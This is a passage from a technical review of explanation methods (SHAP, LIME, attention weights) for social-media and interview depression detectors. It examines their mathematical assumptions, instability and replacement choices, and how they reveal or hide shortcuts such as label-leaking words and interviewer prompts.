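Lundberg and Lee instead use local accuracy, missingness (an absent input gets zero) and consistency. Consistency means that if a detector changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every context, the word's value cannot fall. They claim that only the Shapley value has all three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) disproved this in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* with a rule that always adds the inputs in one fixed order. In the example, such a rule could use only the first row of the table, which gives "sleep" 0.20 and "cannot" nothing, although the detector responds to both words in the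 same way. The fixed-order rule has all three properties, so symmetry is also needed to single out the Shapley value.

Additivity is the hardest property to justify. Kumar and colleagues cite a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient", and they point out that it suits models that are sums. Detectors that respond to combinations of words are not sums. In an extreme case, where a model multiplies several independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same Shapley value, even if one is far larger than the rest.

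All these properties apply only after every version of the post has a score. They determine how to divide the credit among the words, but they don't establish that removing words was a sensible test.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit the way SHAP does. They described a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They then asked 30 people to divide a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In a second task, 52 people divided a cash prize among three men. The most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method. Because the participants knew the scoring rules, this is better evidence than asking people whether an explanation sounds right. But it only shows that people find the division fair when there are two or three inputs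 and every combination makes sense.

### Calculating SHAP for a real post

Computing exact Shapley values for a post of n words requires scoring all 2ⁿ versions made by keeping or removing each word, so every extra word doubles the work. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compare 24 algorithms that make the calculation manageable. The algorithms differ in how they estimate the values and how they define removing an input, so two methods called SHAP can give different results.

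**KernelSHAP** works with any detector. Lundberg and Lee showed that a linear surrogate like LIME's returns the Shapley values if each version of the post has the weight

π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where k is the number of words left in the version and C(n, k) is the number of versions with k words. For the full post and the post with no removable words, the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match both scores. In the example, the other six versions all have a weight of ⅓, and the fit gives 0.467, 0.117 and 0.117 again.

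LIME gives less weight to versions of a post that have lost more words, whereas KernelSHAP gives the least weight to versions that have lost about half their words and the most to those that have lost very few or nearly all. In a text of 15 words, a version with one word left has the same weight as a version with one word missing, and about 1,700 times the weight of a version with seven words left. SHAP therefore depends heavily on versions that have lost almost every word, so although it explains a single prediction, it doesn't describe the detector's behaviour on similar posts in the way LIME tries to.

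For longer posts, KernelSHAP scores a random sample of versions of the post, so its output can change from run to run. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) measured this variation on a BERT classifier that labels business reviews as positive or negative. The study ran KernelSHAP five times on each of 500 reviews, changing only the random seed.

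| Versions scored per review | Rank correlation between runs | Top five words shared by two runs | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33.4 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123.3 |

With 200 versions, two runs on the same review agreed on only about one of the top five words. Stability was already much worse for texts of 20 words or word pieces than for shorter ones. Yang and colleagues explain that single words and short phrases can strongly affect the label, and that a sample is less likely to include any given phrase as the text gets longer. An older method, which samples whole orderings of the words, was more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it took about three minutes per review. Even at 33 seconds per post, explaining every post of a user with 969 posts would take about nine hours on a fast graphics processor.

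Yang and colleagues propose training a second network to predict the SHAP values. This network takes under 50 milliseconds per text and gives the same values each time it runs on the same text. However, the explanation is then a prediction from an opaque model, and it can be wrong in ways that repeated runs would not reveal.

**TreeSHAP** computes SHAP values without sampling, but it works only for decision trees and ensembles of them, such as random forests and XGBoost. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes an algorithm that goes down each tree once, tracking what proportion of all feature sets would reach each leaf, instead of trying every set separately. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the number of steps grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 50 leaves each, a depth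 of 6 and 30 features, that is on the order of 180,000 steps, compared with about 160 trillion for the direct calculation. TreeSHAP can therefore give exact, repeatable values for a detector that feeds word counts into XGBoost, but it cannot be used on a fine-tuned BERT.

**The partition explainer** arranges the words in a hierarchy of groups and divides the credit first among the largest groups, then within each one. According to SHAP's documentation, with a balanced hierarchy the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of doubling with each added input. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that counts only the orders in which the members of a group stay together.

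If "cannot sleep" is a group, the two of the example's six orders that put "diagnosed" between "cannot" and "sleep" are excluded. The averages become 0.45 for "diagnosed" and 0.125 each for "cannot" and "sleep", so the phrase gets 0.25 and the total is still 0.70.

The grouping has to suit the post. If the hierarchy joined "diagnosed" with "cannot" instead, "cannot" would get 0.125 and "sleep" only 0.10, even though the detector responds to both words identically. When the number of model evaluations is limited, the partition explainer stops before reaching single words and assigns credit to a whole group. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook recommends this for text, where neighbouring words form a natural unit.

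BERT-type models split rarer words into pieces, and SHAP gives each piece its own value. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), a study of detecting cognitive impairment from speech, combines these values into one per word before showing them.

### What replaces a removed word

Developers can remove a word from the input of a detector that counts words by setting its count to zero. If the detector reads sentences, they have to delete the word from the text or put something in its place. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) tries both deleting the word and replacing it with the marker for an unknown word. *More Than Words* (2021) uses the unknown-word marker for SHAP, while Yang and colleagues use the padding marker that normally fills out short texts. By default, SHAP's text software inserts the model's mask marker, or "…"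 if the model has none.

None of these is neutral. BERT learned to guess masked words from their context, so "I was [MASK] last year" may still partly suggest "diagnosed" to the model. The unknown-word and padding markers rarely appear in the middle of a real post.

For detectors that use numerical features, KernelSHAP usually replaces a removed feature with values from a *background* set of other posts or users. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear detector with independent features, the SHAP value of word i is then its weight wᵢ times the difference between its feature value xᵢ and the average of that feature. A word can therefore have a nonzero SHAP value even if it isn't in the post. If "holiday" has a negative weight, its absence raises the score compared with the average post, so "holiday" gets a positive SHAP value.

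The choice of replacement can change an explanation completely. The table applies four choices to the same toy detector and the same post.

| What replaces the removed words | Starting score | "diagnosed" | "cannot" | "sleep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.467 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| A mask that raises every score without "diagnosed" by 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.267 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Values from background posts, half of which contain "diagnosed" and none the other two words | 0.35 | 0.233 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
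| Values from one post that contains "diagnosed" but not the other two words | 0.60 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Every row satisfies the properties that uniquely define the Shapley value, yet "diagnosed" is the most important word in the first row and has no importance in the last. Each way of scoring incomplete posts gives its own Shapley value, and the properties do not determine which way to use. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore argue that the uniqueness result is meaningless as a case for SHAP.

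Kumar and colleagues suggest reading SHAP values as explanations of why the detector gave a post its score rather than the score of some reference. The word "diagnosed" accounts for most of the score when the reference is an empty post, but none of it when the reference is another post that mentions a diagnosis. A developer who takes reference posts from a depression forum could therefore accidentally hide a shortcut. To find a shortcut, developers should use reference posts that lack the suspected cue, and anyone who publishes SHAP values should describe the reference used.

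### Correlated features

Some detectors use summary features of a text instead of its words. Ibrahimov and colleagues describe one such detector, by Kerz and colleagues, which covers five conditions and uses linguistic and lexical features. These features often overlap, since someone who uses many words for sadness will also score high on negative emotion in general. SHAP has two ways of handling this overlap.

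*Interventional* SHAP replaces the removed features without regard to the ones that remain. It never credits a feature that the detector does not use, but it can create impossible combinations, such as a user with many sadness words and no negative words. No such user appeared in the training data, so the detector's score for one is unreliable. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw, and Slack and colleagues exploited it to hide models' bias from SHAP.

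*Conditional* SHAP fills in removed features only with values that are likely given the remaining features. This keeps the combinations realistic, but correlated features share credit even if the detector uses just one of them. Sundararajan and Najmi showed this with a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional SHAP still gave those seven non-zero values. Similarly, if a depression detector ignores the time of posting, conditional SHAP could still credit a 3 a.m. timestamp because people who write about insomnia tend to post at night.

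Kumar and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether correlated features should share credit, as they do in conditional SHAP. An auditor checking whether a detector indirectly uses gender or race may want them to, because a proxy for race can do the same harm as race itself. But conditional SHAP is misleading about what the detector relied on, so interventional SHAP is the better default for that question.

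The conditional version also depends on how many features the developer lists. Suppose the developer adds a yes-or-no flag for insomnia that always agrees with the feature "cannot sleep". By the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive for duplicates, the value of "diagnosed" falls from 0.45 to 0.433 and the total for insomnia rises from 0.25 to 0.267, even though the detector's scores for real posts don't change. The shift is small here, but several duplicates would make it larger.

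SHAP values can differ even when they are calculated exactly. TreeSHAP has an interventional version and a path-dependent one, which estimates the missing features from the training examples that went down each branch. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two disagree whenever features are correlated. If a paper says only "we used TreeSHAP", readers can't tell which version produced its values.

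### SHAP in clinical studies of depression

*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* (Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo, 2025) covers 20 studies of clinical depression detection, 70% of which used SHAP as their main explanatory tool. Most of the studies used health records or surveys, and a few used brain recordings, biomarkers or interviews. The review lists none of them as a study of social media posts, so the 70% figure reflects SHAP's popularity in a related field.

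The review reports that 15% of studies used LIME, 5% used both SHAP and LIME, and 10% used neither. These figures don't quite match its own table, where 14 studies used SHAP (including one that also used LIME), two used LIME alone, and four (20%) used neither.

Trelles and colleagues give three reasons for SHAP's popularity. The first is its mathematical guarantees, which they say make it attractive in clinics, where explanations must be reliable and defensible. The guarantees are too weak to support this. They ensure that the values add up and that equivalent features get equal credit, but all four rows of the table of replacements above satisfy them.

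The review's second reason for preferring SHAP to LIME is that LIME's explanations vary with the random seed. They do, but Yang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's do too. The argument is stronger for the kinds of models in the review, because 13 of the 14 studies that used SHAP included a random forest or XGBoost, for which TreeSHAP can give exact values. It doesn't apply to a BERT-type detector of social media posts, where SHAP usually has to sample or group words. Burger and colleagues measured LIME's stability in a different way, so their results and Yang's cannot show which method is more stable on text.

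The third reason is that SHAP turns predictions into terms a clinician can understand. The review's example is a patient whose high risk comes from insomnia (20%), loss of pleasure (35%) and earlier treatment (18%). However, these terms come from the model's features, not from SHAP. If a model uses questionnaire answers and has a feature called "insomnia", any attribution method would mention insomnia in its explanation. When a detector's features are words, the explanation can only show how much each word contributed.

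The review also reports that studies combining SHAP with LIME had higher F1 scores (p = 0.021), but only one study in its table used both, which is hardly enough to show a pattern. Trelles and colleagues suggest that the scores were higher because the teams using both methods were more careful in general, and they rightly warn that explaining a model doesn't make it more accurate.

### Reading a SHAP value

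In the insomnia example, "Insomnia, 20%" means at most that the insomnia feature accounts for a fifth of the difference between this patient's score and a reference score. Readers may make the serious mistake of thinking that insomnia makes up, or caused, a fifth of the patient's depression.

In the toy example, "diagnosed" accounts for exactly two thirds of the 0.70. That share reflects how the detector responds to the word, not how much a diagnosis contributes to this person's depression or whether it caused the illness. The same is true of "cannot" and "sleep", though their share can look like a medical finding because insomnia is a symptom of depression. Percentages become even more confusing when some values are negative. If one word adds 0.50 and another subtracts 0.20, the first accounts for 167% of the resulting 0.30 difference.

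A SHAP value also doesn't predict how the score would change if the input changed. Deleting "sleep" from the full post lowers the score by 0.20, but the word's SHAP value is 0.117 because it averages the word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which even the direction is misleading. A model's score rises with its single input up to a value of 1 and falls after that. For a person at exactly 1, the SHAP value is large and positive, but increasing the input would lower the score. If the input were the number of posts per day, someone could easily conclude, wrongly, that posting more would raise their score.

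The average also doesn't show whether a detector needs two words together or just either one. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) compares two such cases. In a version adapted to depression, one detector adds 0.40 to the score only if a post contains both "hopeless" and "empty", while another adds 0.40 if it contains either word. For a post with both words, SHAP gives each word 0.20 in both cases. But deleting "hopeless" from that post removes the whole 0.40 in the first detector and changes nothing in the second. A person who asks whether one word got them flagged needs to know what happens when that word is deleted, which takes running the detector once more.

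Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists also misunderstood what SHAP's output represented and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. A safer description of the example would state what the post is being compared with and describe only the score: "Compared with the same post without these three words, the detector's score is 0.70 higher, and SHAP assigns 0.47 of that to 'diagnosed'."

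## Global explanations and the shortcuts they expose

Most published global explanations are averages of local ones. A developer runs SHAP or LIME on hundreds of posts and combines the results into a ranking of words for the whole dataset. The ranking can reveal a shortcut that nobody would notice in a single post, but it can also hide one, depending on how the developer combines the results and which posts are included.

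### From single posts to a ranking

The usual SHAP ranking takes a word's SHAP value in every post, drops the sign and averages:

importance of word j = ( |φ₁ⱼ| + |φ₂ⱼ| + … + |φₙⱼ| ) / n

Here φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of word j in post i, and n is the number of posts. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative values from cancelling out. The invented figures below are for 100 posts, and each word has a value of zero in the posts that lack it.

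| Word | Posts containing it | SHAP value in those posts | Mean | Mean without signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sleep" | 40 | +0.10 in 20 posts, −0.10 in 20 | 0 | 0.040 |
| "tired" | 50 | +0.06 | +0.030 | 0.030 |
| "worthless" | 2 | +0.50 | +0.010 | 0.010 |

In this example, "sleep" raises the score after "cannot" and lowers it after "good". These contributions average to zero, so the word appears to have no effect on the detector's score. Averaging their absolute values ranks "sleep" first but doesn't show the direction of its effect, and most readers will assume that the word always counts towards depression.

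"Worthless" ranks last even though it determines the classification of both posts that contain it, where it could raise a score from 0.30 to 0.80. With a vocabulary of 1,500 words, it would probably rank below the ten or twenty words that a paper lists. Averaging only over the posts that contain a word would put "worthless" first, but then a word from one unusual post could also top the list.

A *summary plot*, or beeswarm plot, keeps more of the detail. Each word has a row, with a dot for each post placed by the word's SHAP value in that post. The dots for "sleep" would cluster on both sides of zero, so a reader could see that the word raises the model's score in some posts and lowers it in others. But a dot's colour normally shows only the word's own count or TF-IDF value, so the plot wouldn't show that the direction depends on the nearby words "cannot" and "good".

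LIME's global version, SP-LIME, selects posts for a person to read. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to run LIME on many posts and give each word an overall importance, the square root of its summed absolute weights. It then repeatedly picks the post that adds the most importance in words not yet covered, so that someone with time for only three explanations sees a range of words instead of three posts about insomnia. A rare word like "worthless" can still be left out because its overall importance is low.

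A linear detector's coefficients apply to every post, so they explain it globally without averaging. Ranking words by coefficient compares their effect per unit of the feature, regardless of how often they occur, so a rare word such as "worthless" could come first. But a linear detector that counts single words has only one coefficient for "sleep", so it gives the word the same weight in "cannot sleep" and "good sleep".

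A developer draws a *partial dependence plot* by setting one feature to the same value in every post, averaging the detector's scores, and repeating this for other values. For example, the toy detector from the earlier sections might score 100 posts, ten of which contain "cannot" and none of which contain "diagnosed". Adding "sleep" raises the score by 0.30 in those ten posts and doesn't change it in the other ninety, so the average rises by only 0.03. An individual conditional expectation plot, which has a separate line for each post, would show the ten steep lines. Ibrahimov and colleagues list both kinds of plot as underused in this field.

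### Readable features for five conditions

Kerz, Zanwar and colleagues (2023), in *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior*, built separate detectors for ADHD, anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression and stress. For the first four, they used Reddit posts from SMHD, Cohan and colleagues' dataset, and kept one post per user. That left 7,818 users with a depression diagnosis, 4,963 with an anxiety diagnosis, and about as many controls for each. The stress data came from Dreaddit, about 3,500 Reddit posts that crowd workers labelled as stressed or not.

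One type of detector was a recurrent network that took as input 498 measurements of the language in each sentence, rather than the words themselves. Some measurements were general, such as sentence length, readability and *cohesion* (repeated words and connectives that tie sentences together). Others came from lexicons that rate or sort words by emotion and meaning. Kerz and colleagues used SP-LIME to score these measurements in groups.

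The other type was MentalRoBERTa, a BERT-type model trained on mental-health forums. They explained it using LIME and AGRAD, which multiplies each attention weight by how much the model's error would fall if that weight rose. (They did not use SHAP, although Ibrahimov and colleagues credit them with it in their survey.) They took the ten most important words in each test post and looked them up in LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories.

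| Condition | F1, best recurrent network | F1, MentalRoBERTa | Leading general feature group, with its share of importance | Share of MentalRoBERTa's top words in LIWC's "cognitive processes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 58.6 | 64.7 | style, 21.3% | 8.6% |
| Anxiety | 64.8 | 70.5 | cohesion, 22.3% | 15.0% |
| Bipolar disorder | 64.2 | 71.8 | vocabulary, 23.0% | 13.5% |
| Depression | 62.9 | 70.1 | cohesion, 24.1% | 12.9% |
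| Stress | 70.8 | 81.6 | style, 31.8% | 17.6% |

An equal split among the five general groups would give each 20%. For anxiety, four of the five lie between 20.4% and 22.3%, so "cohesion matters most" is a weak finding. Post length may also affect the ranking, because users with depression or anxiety wrote posts about a fifth longer on average than controls did, and measures of repetition and vocabulary can change with length. A ranking of feature groups cannot distinguish a symptom from a tendency to write more.

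Kerz and colleagues connect the cognitive words to rumination, the habit of repeatedly going over distressing thoughts. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. LIWC's cognitive category includes everyday words like "think", "know" and "because". Their 13% share would be evidence of reliance on them only if they made up a clearly smaller share of all words in the posts. The category also ranks first for all five conditions, though only narrowly for ADHD, so it can't distinguish depression from stress.

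The paper reports the AGRAD results in its main text and the LIME results in a supplement because AGRAD showed larger differences between its models. Larger differences don't make AGRAD the more faithful method.

The high score for stress is probably due to the data, as Kerz and colleagues themselves suggest. Cohan and colleagues had removed posts containing mental-health terms from SMHD, so the depression detector had to work with posts on other subjects. The Dreaddit posts still contained the words that led crowd workers to label them as stressed, and a stress detector can look for those words.

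### Depression words in Arabic tweets

*Explainable detection of depression in Arabic tweets* (Salehi, Raissi and colleagues, 2026) uses words as features, and its ranking looks far more clinical. Expert annotators had labelled 21.4% of the study's 3,079 tweets from Saudi Arabia as depressed. The detector is a random forest of 100 decision trees that uses TF-IDF values for 1,500 words and word pairs. Salehi and colleagues added artificial examples of depressed tweets to the training data to balance the classes, then ran TreeSHAP on the 616 test tweets.

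| Term (transliterated) | Translation in the paper | Mean SHAP value without signs |
|---|---|---|
| *mafini* | lack of energy | 0.031 |
| *nafsiyati* | my psyche, psychological distress | 0.029 |
| *khumul* | lethargy | 0.018 |
| *diqa* | distress | 0.015 |
| *mafini taqa* | I have no energy | 0.014 |

Salehi and colleagues match these terms to the DSM-5 depression symptoms of loss of energy, distress and loss of pleasure, and call the match a "powerful validation" of what the model learned. They add that clinicians still need to review the terms.

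The match depends heavily on translation. *Mafini* alone means roughly "not in me" and gets its sense of low energy from the word that often follows it. Salehi and colleagues translate *diqa* as "distress" in their abstract but as "tired" in their discussion, where they also render "I have no energy" as "emotional numbness". None of the five terms plainly expresses loss of pleasure. The DSM-5 criteria are broad enough that a sympathetic reader can match almost any unhappy word to one of them.

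Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of how well the detector works. The detector classified 80% of the test tweets correctly, but labelling every tweet "not depressed" would have got 79% right. It found 56% of the depressed tweets. In cross-validation, a logistic regression found 68%, against 53% for the forest, and also ranked tweets better overall. Salehi and colleagues preferred the forest because TreeSHAP can explain it exactly and because, unlike a coefficient, it can respond to context. Giving up performance for explainability seems odd here, since the coefficients of the logistic regression can be read without SHAP.

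The effect of the word *abi* depended on context. It raised the score in some tweets and lowered it in others, perhaps partly because this spelling can mean either "I want" or "my father" in Gulf Arabic. *Inkhadhalt* ("I was let down") is rare but can be decisive. It ranks only 14th overall, but it added 0.33 to the score of one tweet, over ten times the highest average in the table.

Salehi and colleagues also checked the errors and found that none of the 58 depressed tweets that the detector missed contained *mafini* or *nafsiyati*. They take this as confirmation of the detector's logic, but that is close to circular, because tweets without the words that raise the score tend to get low scores. The figures for false alarms are more useful. *Khumul* ("lethargy") appeared in 19.4% of the 67 tweets that the detector wrongly flagged, so a developer knows that people often mention lethargy in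 tweets that the annotators did not consider depressed.

The detector did much worse on a second collection of 10,000 Arabic tweets, half of them labelled depressed, finding only 26% of the depressed ones. Yet 16 of its 20 most important terms were the same as before, which Salehi and colleagues present as evidence that the markers are stable. The same trained forest produced both rankings, so the overlap shows mainly that its rules hadn't changed. The top term on the new tweets was the Arabic word for "depression", up from 12th on the original data. Salehi and colleagues concede that such words may leak the label, and suggest retesting the detector without them.

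### "Diagnosed" and other leftovers

A word can leak the label if researchers used it to collect or label the data. In the example post, "diagnosed" has a SHAP value of 0.467 and "sleep" has 0.117. Suppose 40 of 100 posts are anchor posts like this one, and the other 60 contain none of the three removable words. Across all 100 posts, the average values are 0.187 for "diagnosed" and 0.047 for "sleep". "Diagnosed" ranks first, so the developer can see that something is wrong.

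Now suppose the developer cleans the test set but doesn't retrain the detector. If only one post in 100 still contains "diagnosed", its average falls to 0.005 and the word is easy to miss. The detector hasn't changed, and would still give 0.60 to someone who wrote only that a sister was diagnosed. A global explanation covers only the posts used to produce it, so a developer looking for a shortcut has to include posts with the suspected cue, or add the cue to ordinary posts and see how the scores change.

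Drug names are harder to judge. Someone who mentions sertraline, an antidepressant, may well have depression, so the word isn't an accident of data collection like "diagnosed". But it identifies people a doctor has already treated. If a detector is meant to find people *before* they reach a clinic, relying on drug names would make it miss them, even though its explanations would look medically sound.

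A forum's topic can also serve as a shortcut. If the depressed posts come from a depression forum and the controls from forums about cooking or football, a detector can score well by recognising talk about mental health. Its top words might be "therapist", "meds" and "episode". This shortcut is hard to spot because those words seem relevant to depression, unlike "Disneyland", which *MentalRoBERTa-Caps* reports that LIME highlighted in misclassified posts. Yates and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing controls who wrote in similar forums. Without such matching, a ranking of words does not show whether the detector has recognised depression or discussion of it.

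### An interviewer's questions

The clearest demonstration of a shortcut comes from interviews rather than social media posts. DAIC-WOZ is a collection of 189 interviews conducted by Ellie, an on-screen character whose hidden operator chooses from 191 fixed prompts. The labels come from the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its item on self-harm. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained some detectors on only the participants' answers and others on only Ellie's words, then tested them on 35 interviews.

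| Detector | F1, participant's words only | F1, Ellie's words only |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, a BERT-type model for long texts | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The detectors did better when they read only Ellie's fixed prompts and none of the words of the person they were assessing. With so few interviews the margins are small, but it is surprising that the prompts work at all. The scores correspond to five errors instead of nine for Longformer, and four instead of five for the graph network.

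The graph network made it possible to find out why, because it gives every word its own probability of indicating depression and so provides a global list of keywords. Burdisso and colleagues plotted where those keywords occurred in each interview. The keywords were scattered throughout the participants' answers, but in Ellie's words they clustered in one stretch after the halfway point, where she asks about past mental-health problems. Longformer scored 0.84 using only the second half of Ellie's words and 0.60 using only the first half.

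In one interview, the graph network relied on just four questions, which did not include "have you been diagnosed with depression". Ellie can ask anyone the diagnosis question, but a "yes" leads to follow-ups such as how long ago the diagnosis was. Like the word "diagnosed" in the example post, those follow-ups appear because the person already has a diagnosis.

The keywords alone would probably not have exposed this shortcut, because "therapy", "cope" and "diagnosed" would look sensible in a ranking for a depression detector. It became visible only when Burdisso and colleagues separated the speakers and plotted the words by position. For social media, a developer could similarly break a ranking down by forum, by date, or by whether the user wrote the words or quoted them.

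Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same pattern in two more datasets. On Italian interviews with 116 people, a Longformer trained on the interviewer's words scored 0.98, against 0.79 for one trained on the participants' words. They also tested the DAIC-WOZ detectors on 47 interviews that had not been used to choose the models. There, the Longformer scored lower with Ellie's words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68), while the graph network still scored slightly higher with Ellie's (0.62 against 0.59). The shortcut is real, but it works less well than the early scores suggested, even on interviews from the same collection.

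Some faults do not appear in a list of features. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026), in *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, removed Ellie's words and built detectors from the participants' language, faces and voices in 180 of these interviews. They enlarged the training data by blending pairs of participants' records. When they deliberately allowed one of each pair to come from the test set, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) rose by 27 to 33 percentage points. Without this leak, combining the separate predictions from language, face and voice gave a macro-F1 of 0.532, compared with about 0.41 for labelling everyone "not depressed". The features are the same with and without the leak, so a ranking of their importance would not show it.

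Hamza-Cherif and Settouti measured global importance by *permutation*, which means they shuffled one type of data among the participants and recorded how far performance fell. For one of their best detectors, shuffling the facial data reduced performance most by one measure, while shuffling the text reduced it most by another, so the most important input depended on the measure even when the detector and dataset stayed the same.

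### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Even without an explanation method, testing a detector on data from another source can reveal that it relies on a shortcut, if the new data doesn't contain the same shortcut. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained depression detectors on some social media platforms and tested them on others in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* They found that performance fell substantially, and identified confounding factors that can make a detector look better than it is.

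Few researchers have followed their example. Of the 67 studies that Tang and colleagues pooled, only five trained on one platform and tested on another. On average, the correlation between prediction and label fell by 42.5 points, but F1 fell by only 4.5%. Those figures are hard to reconcile, and one of the three papers that Tang and colleagues cite for them is about classifying cells, so the size of the loss is uncertain. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) notes that most evaluations still use a single platform, and that the field has no equivalent of the external validation required of clinical prediction models.

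A lower score on new data doesn't prove that a detector used a shortcut. Tweets are short and Reddit posts can be very long, so a real sign of depression, such as extended rumination, may be obvious on one platform and rare on the other. A global explanation can suggest why performance fell in an external test, for example by showing that the top word in the first dataset hardly occurs in the second. Salehi and colleagues had both an external test and a global explanation, but they used the explanation to reassure readers when it could have helped them investigate the fall in recall.

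Developers can also restrict what the detector can use. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) describes detectors that must base their decisions, to varying degrees, on the symptoms in the PHQ-9. Across three social media datasets, they transferred substantially better than a standard BERT-based detector. This improvement on data the detectors had not trained on supports symptom-based features better than a clinical-looking word list does. However, the labels still came from social media, and a detector can transfer well between datasets whose labels share the same errors about who is depressed.

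### Proxy labels against clinical diagnoses

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, compared proxy labels with real diagnoses. Their subject was schizophrenia, so the results apply to depression and anxiety only by analogy, but the proxies are of the same kinds. They trained one detector on each of three groups of Twitter users, with matched controls:

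- 861 followers of an account run by a schizophrenia support organisation
- 412 people who had stated in a tweet that they had schizophrenia
- 153 people whose statements two clinicians had read in context and judged genuine

They tested all three detectors on 88patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia, and 55 controls. Each detector had done well on data labelled like its training data but did poorly on the patients. The one trained on followers of a support organisation did worst, which is unsurprising because such followers include relatives, clinicians and campaigners. The one trained on statements that clinicians had checked did best.

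A global explanation would not have revealed the problem with the followers. The detector might well have ranked "schizophrenia", "medication" and "hospital" at the top, and that ranking would have been faithful, since those words do distinguish people who follow such an account. The mistake was to label followers of the account as having the illness, and an explanation of how the detector predicts its labels can't show whether those labels are right.

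Self-reported diagnoses have a subtler version of the same problem. People who announce a diagnosis in public may write differently from patients who never mention theirs, so a detector can learn signs of openness along with, or instead of, signs of illness. Deleting the announcements removes the word "diagnosed", but the people left in the dataset are still unusually open.

Part of the loss that Ernala and colleagues measured may have come from a change of platform, since all three proxy groups came from Twitter but the study used both Twitter and Facebook data. A fourth detector, trained on the patients' own data, did significantly better than the other three. It had the advantage of being trained and tested on the same population, but it was trained on far fewer people than the detector that used 861 followers.

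Clinical labels remain scarce, and *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) lists proxy labels and the lack of proper control groups among the field's common limitations. Tang and colleagues report that detectors trained on questionnaires or clinical assessments score worse than those trained on crowd-sourced tags. Their statistics for this comparison are inconsistent (a t-value of −0.12 cannot give a p-value below 0.001), but lower scores make sense because a clinician's diagnosis depends on much that the patient never posted.

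## Attention weights as explanations

LIME and SHAP use only a detector's scores. Attention weights are numbers that the detector calculates while producing a score, so a developer can show them without removing words or running the detector again. Papers on depression detection often shade the words in a user's posts by weight and present the darkest ones as the reason for the label. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the weights justify this interpretation.

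### Weighting words, then posts

Many of these detectors are hierarchical attention networks, which average words into a post and then posts into a user. Zogan, Razzak and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable depression detection with multi-aspect features using a hybrid deep learning model*, describe one called MDHAN. It processes a user's tweets as follows:

1. A recurrent network reads tweet i in both directions and produces a hidden state hᵢⱼ for each word j.
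2. A small layer transforms the hidden state: uᵢⱼ = tanh(W hᵢⱼ + b).
3. The network compares the result with a vector q that it learned in training, which gives the word a raw score: eᵢⱼ = uᵢⱼ · q.
4. The softmax function turns the raw scores into weights that sum to one: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ).
5. The weighted average of the hidden states is the tweet's vector: vᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ.
6. A second recurrent network reads the tweet vectors in order, and the network repeats steps 2 to 5 with tweets in place of words. The result is one vector for the user.

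In the invented post, "I was diagnosed last year and I cannot sleep", suppose that "diagnosed" has a raw score of 2, "cannot" and "sleep" have 1 each, and the other words score so low that their weights are practically zero. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72, so the weights are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. If the hidden state is (1, 0) for "diagnosed" and (0, 1) for both "cannot" and "sleep", the post's vector is

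0.576 × (1, 0) + 0.212 × (0, 1) + 0.212 × (0, 1) = (0.576, 0.424)

Suppose the user has two other posts, both with the vector (0, 0), and the three posts have raw scores of 1.5, 0 and 0. Their weights are then 0.691, 0.154 and 0.154. If we leave out the second recurrent network for simplicity, the user's vector is 0.691 × (0.576, 0.424) = (0.398, 0.293). An attention map would colour the first post darkest, and "diagnosed" darkest within it.

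These raw scores and hidden states are extra assumptions. The toy detector's eight scores are enough to calculate LIME and SHAP values, but not attention weights, because two networks could produce the same eight scores with different attention weights.

The weights always sum to one, so every user has a top post, even someone who writes only about football. The size of a weight also depends on how many posts share the total. With equal weights, each post would get 0.0625 if a user had 16 posts and 0.005 if they had 200, the per-user tweet limit that worked best for MDHAN. A weight of 0.05 is therefore below the equal share for a user with 16 posts but ten times the equal share for a user with 200.

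### Many heads and layers

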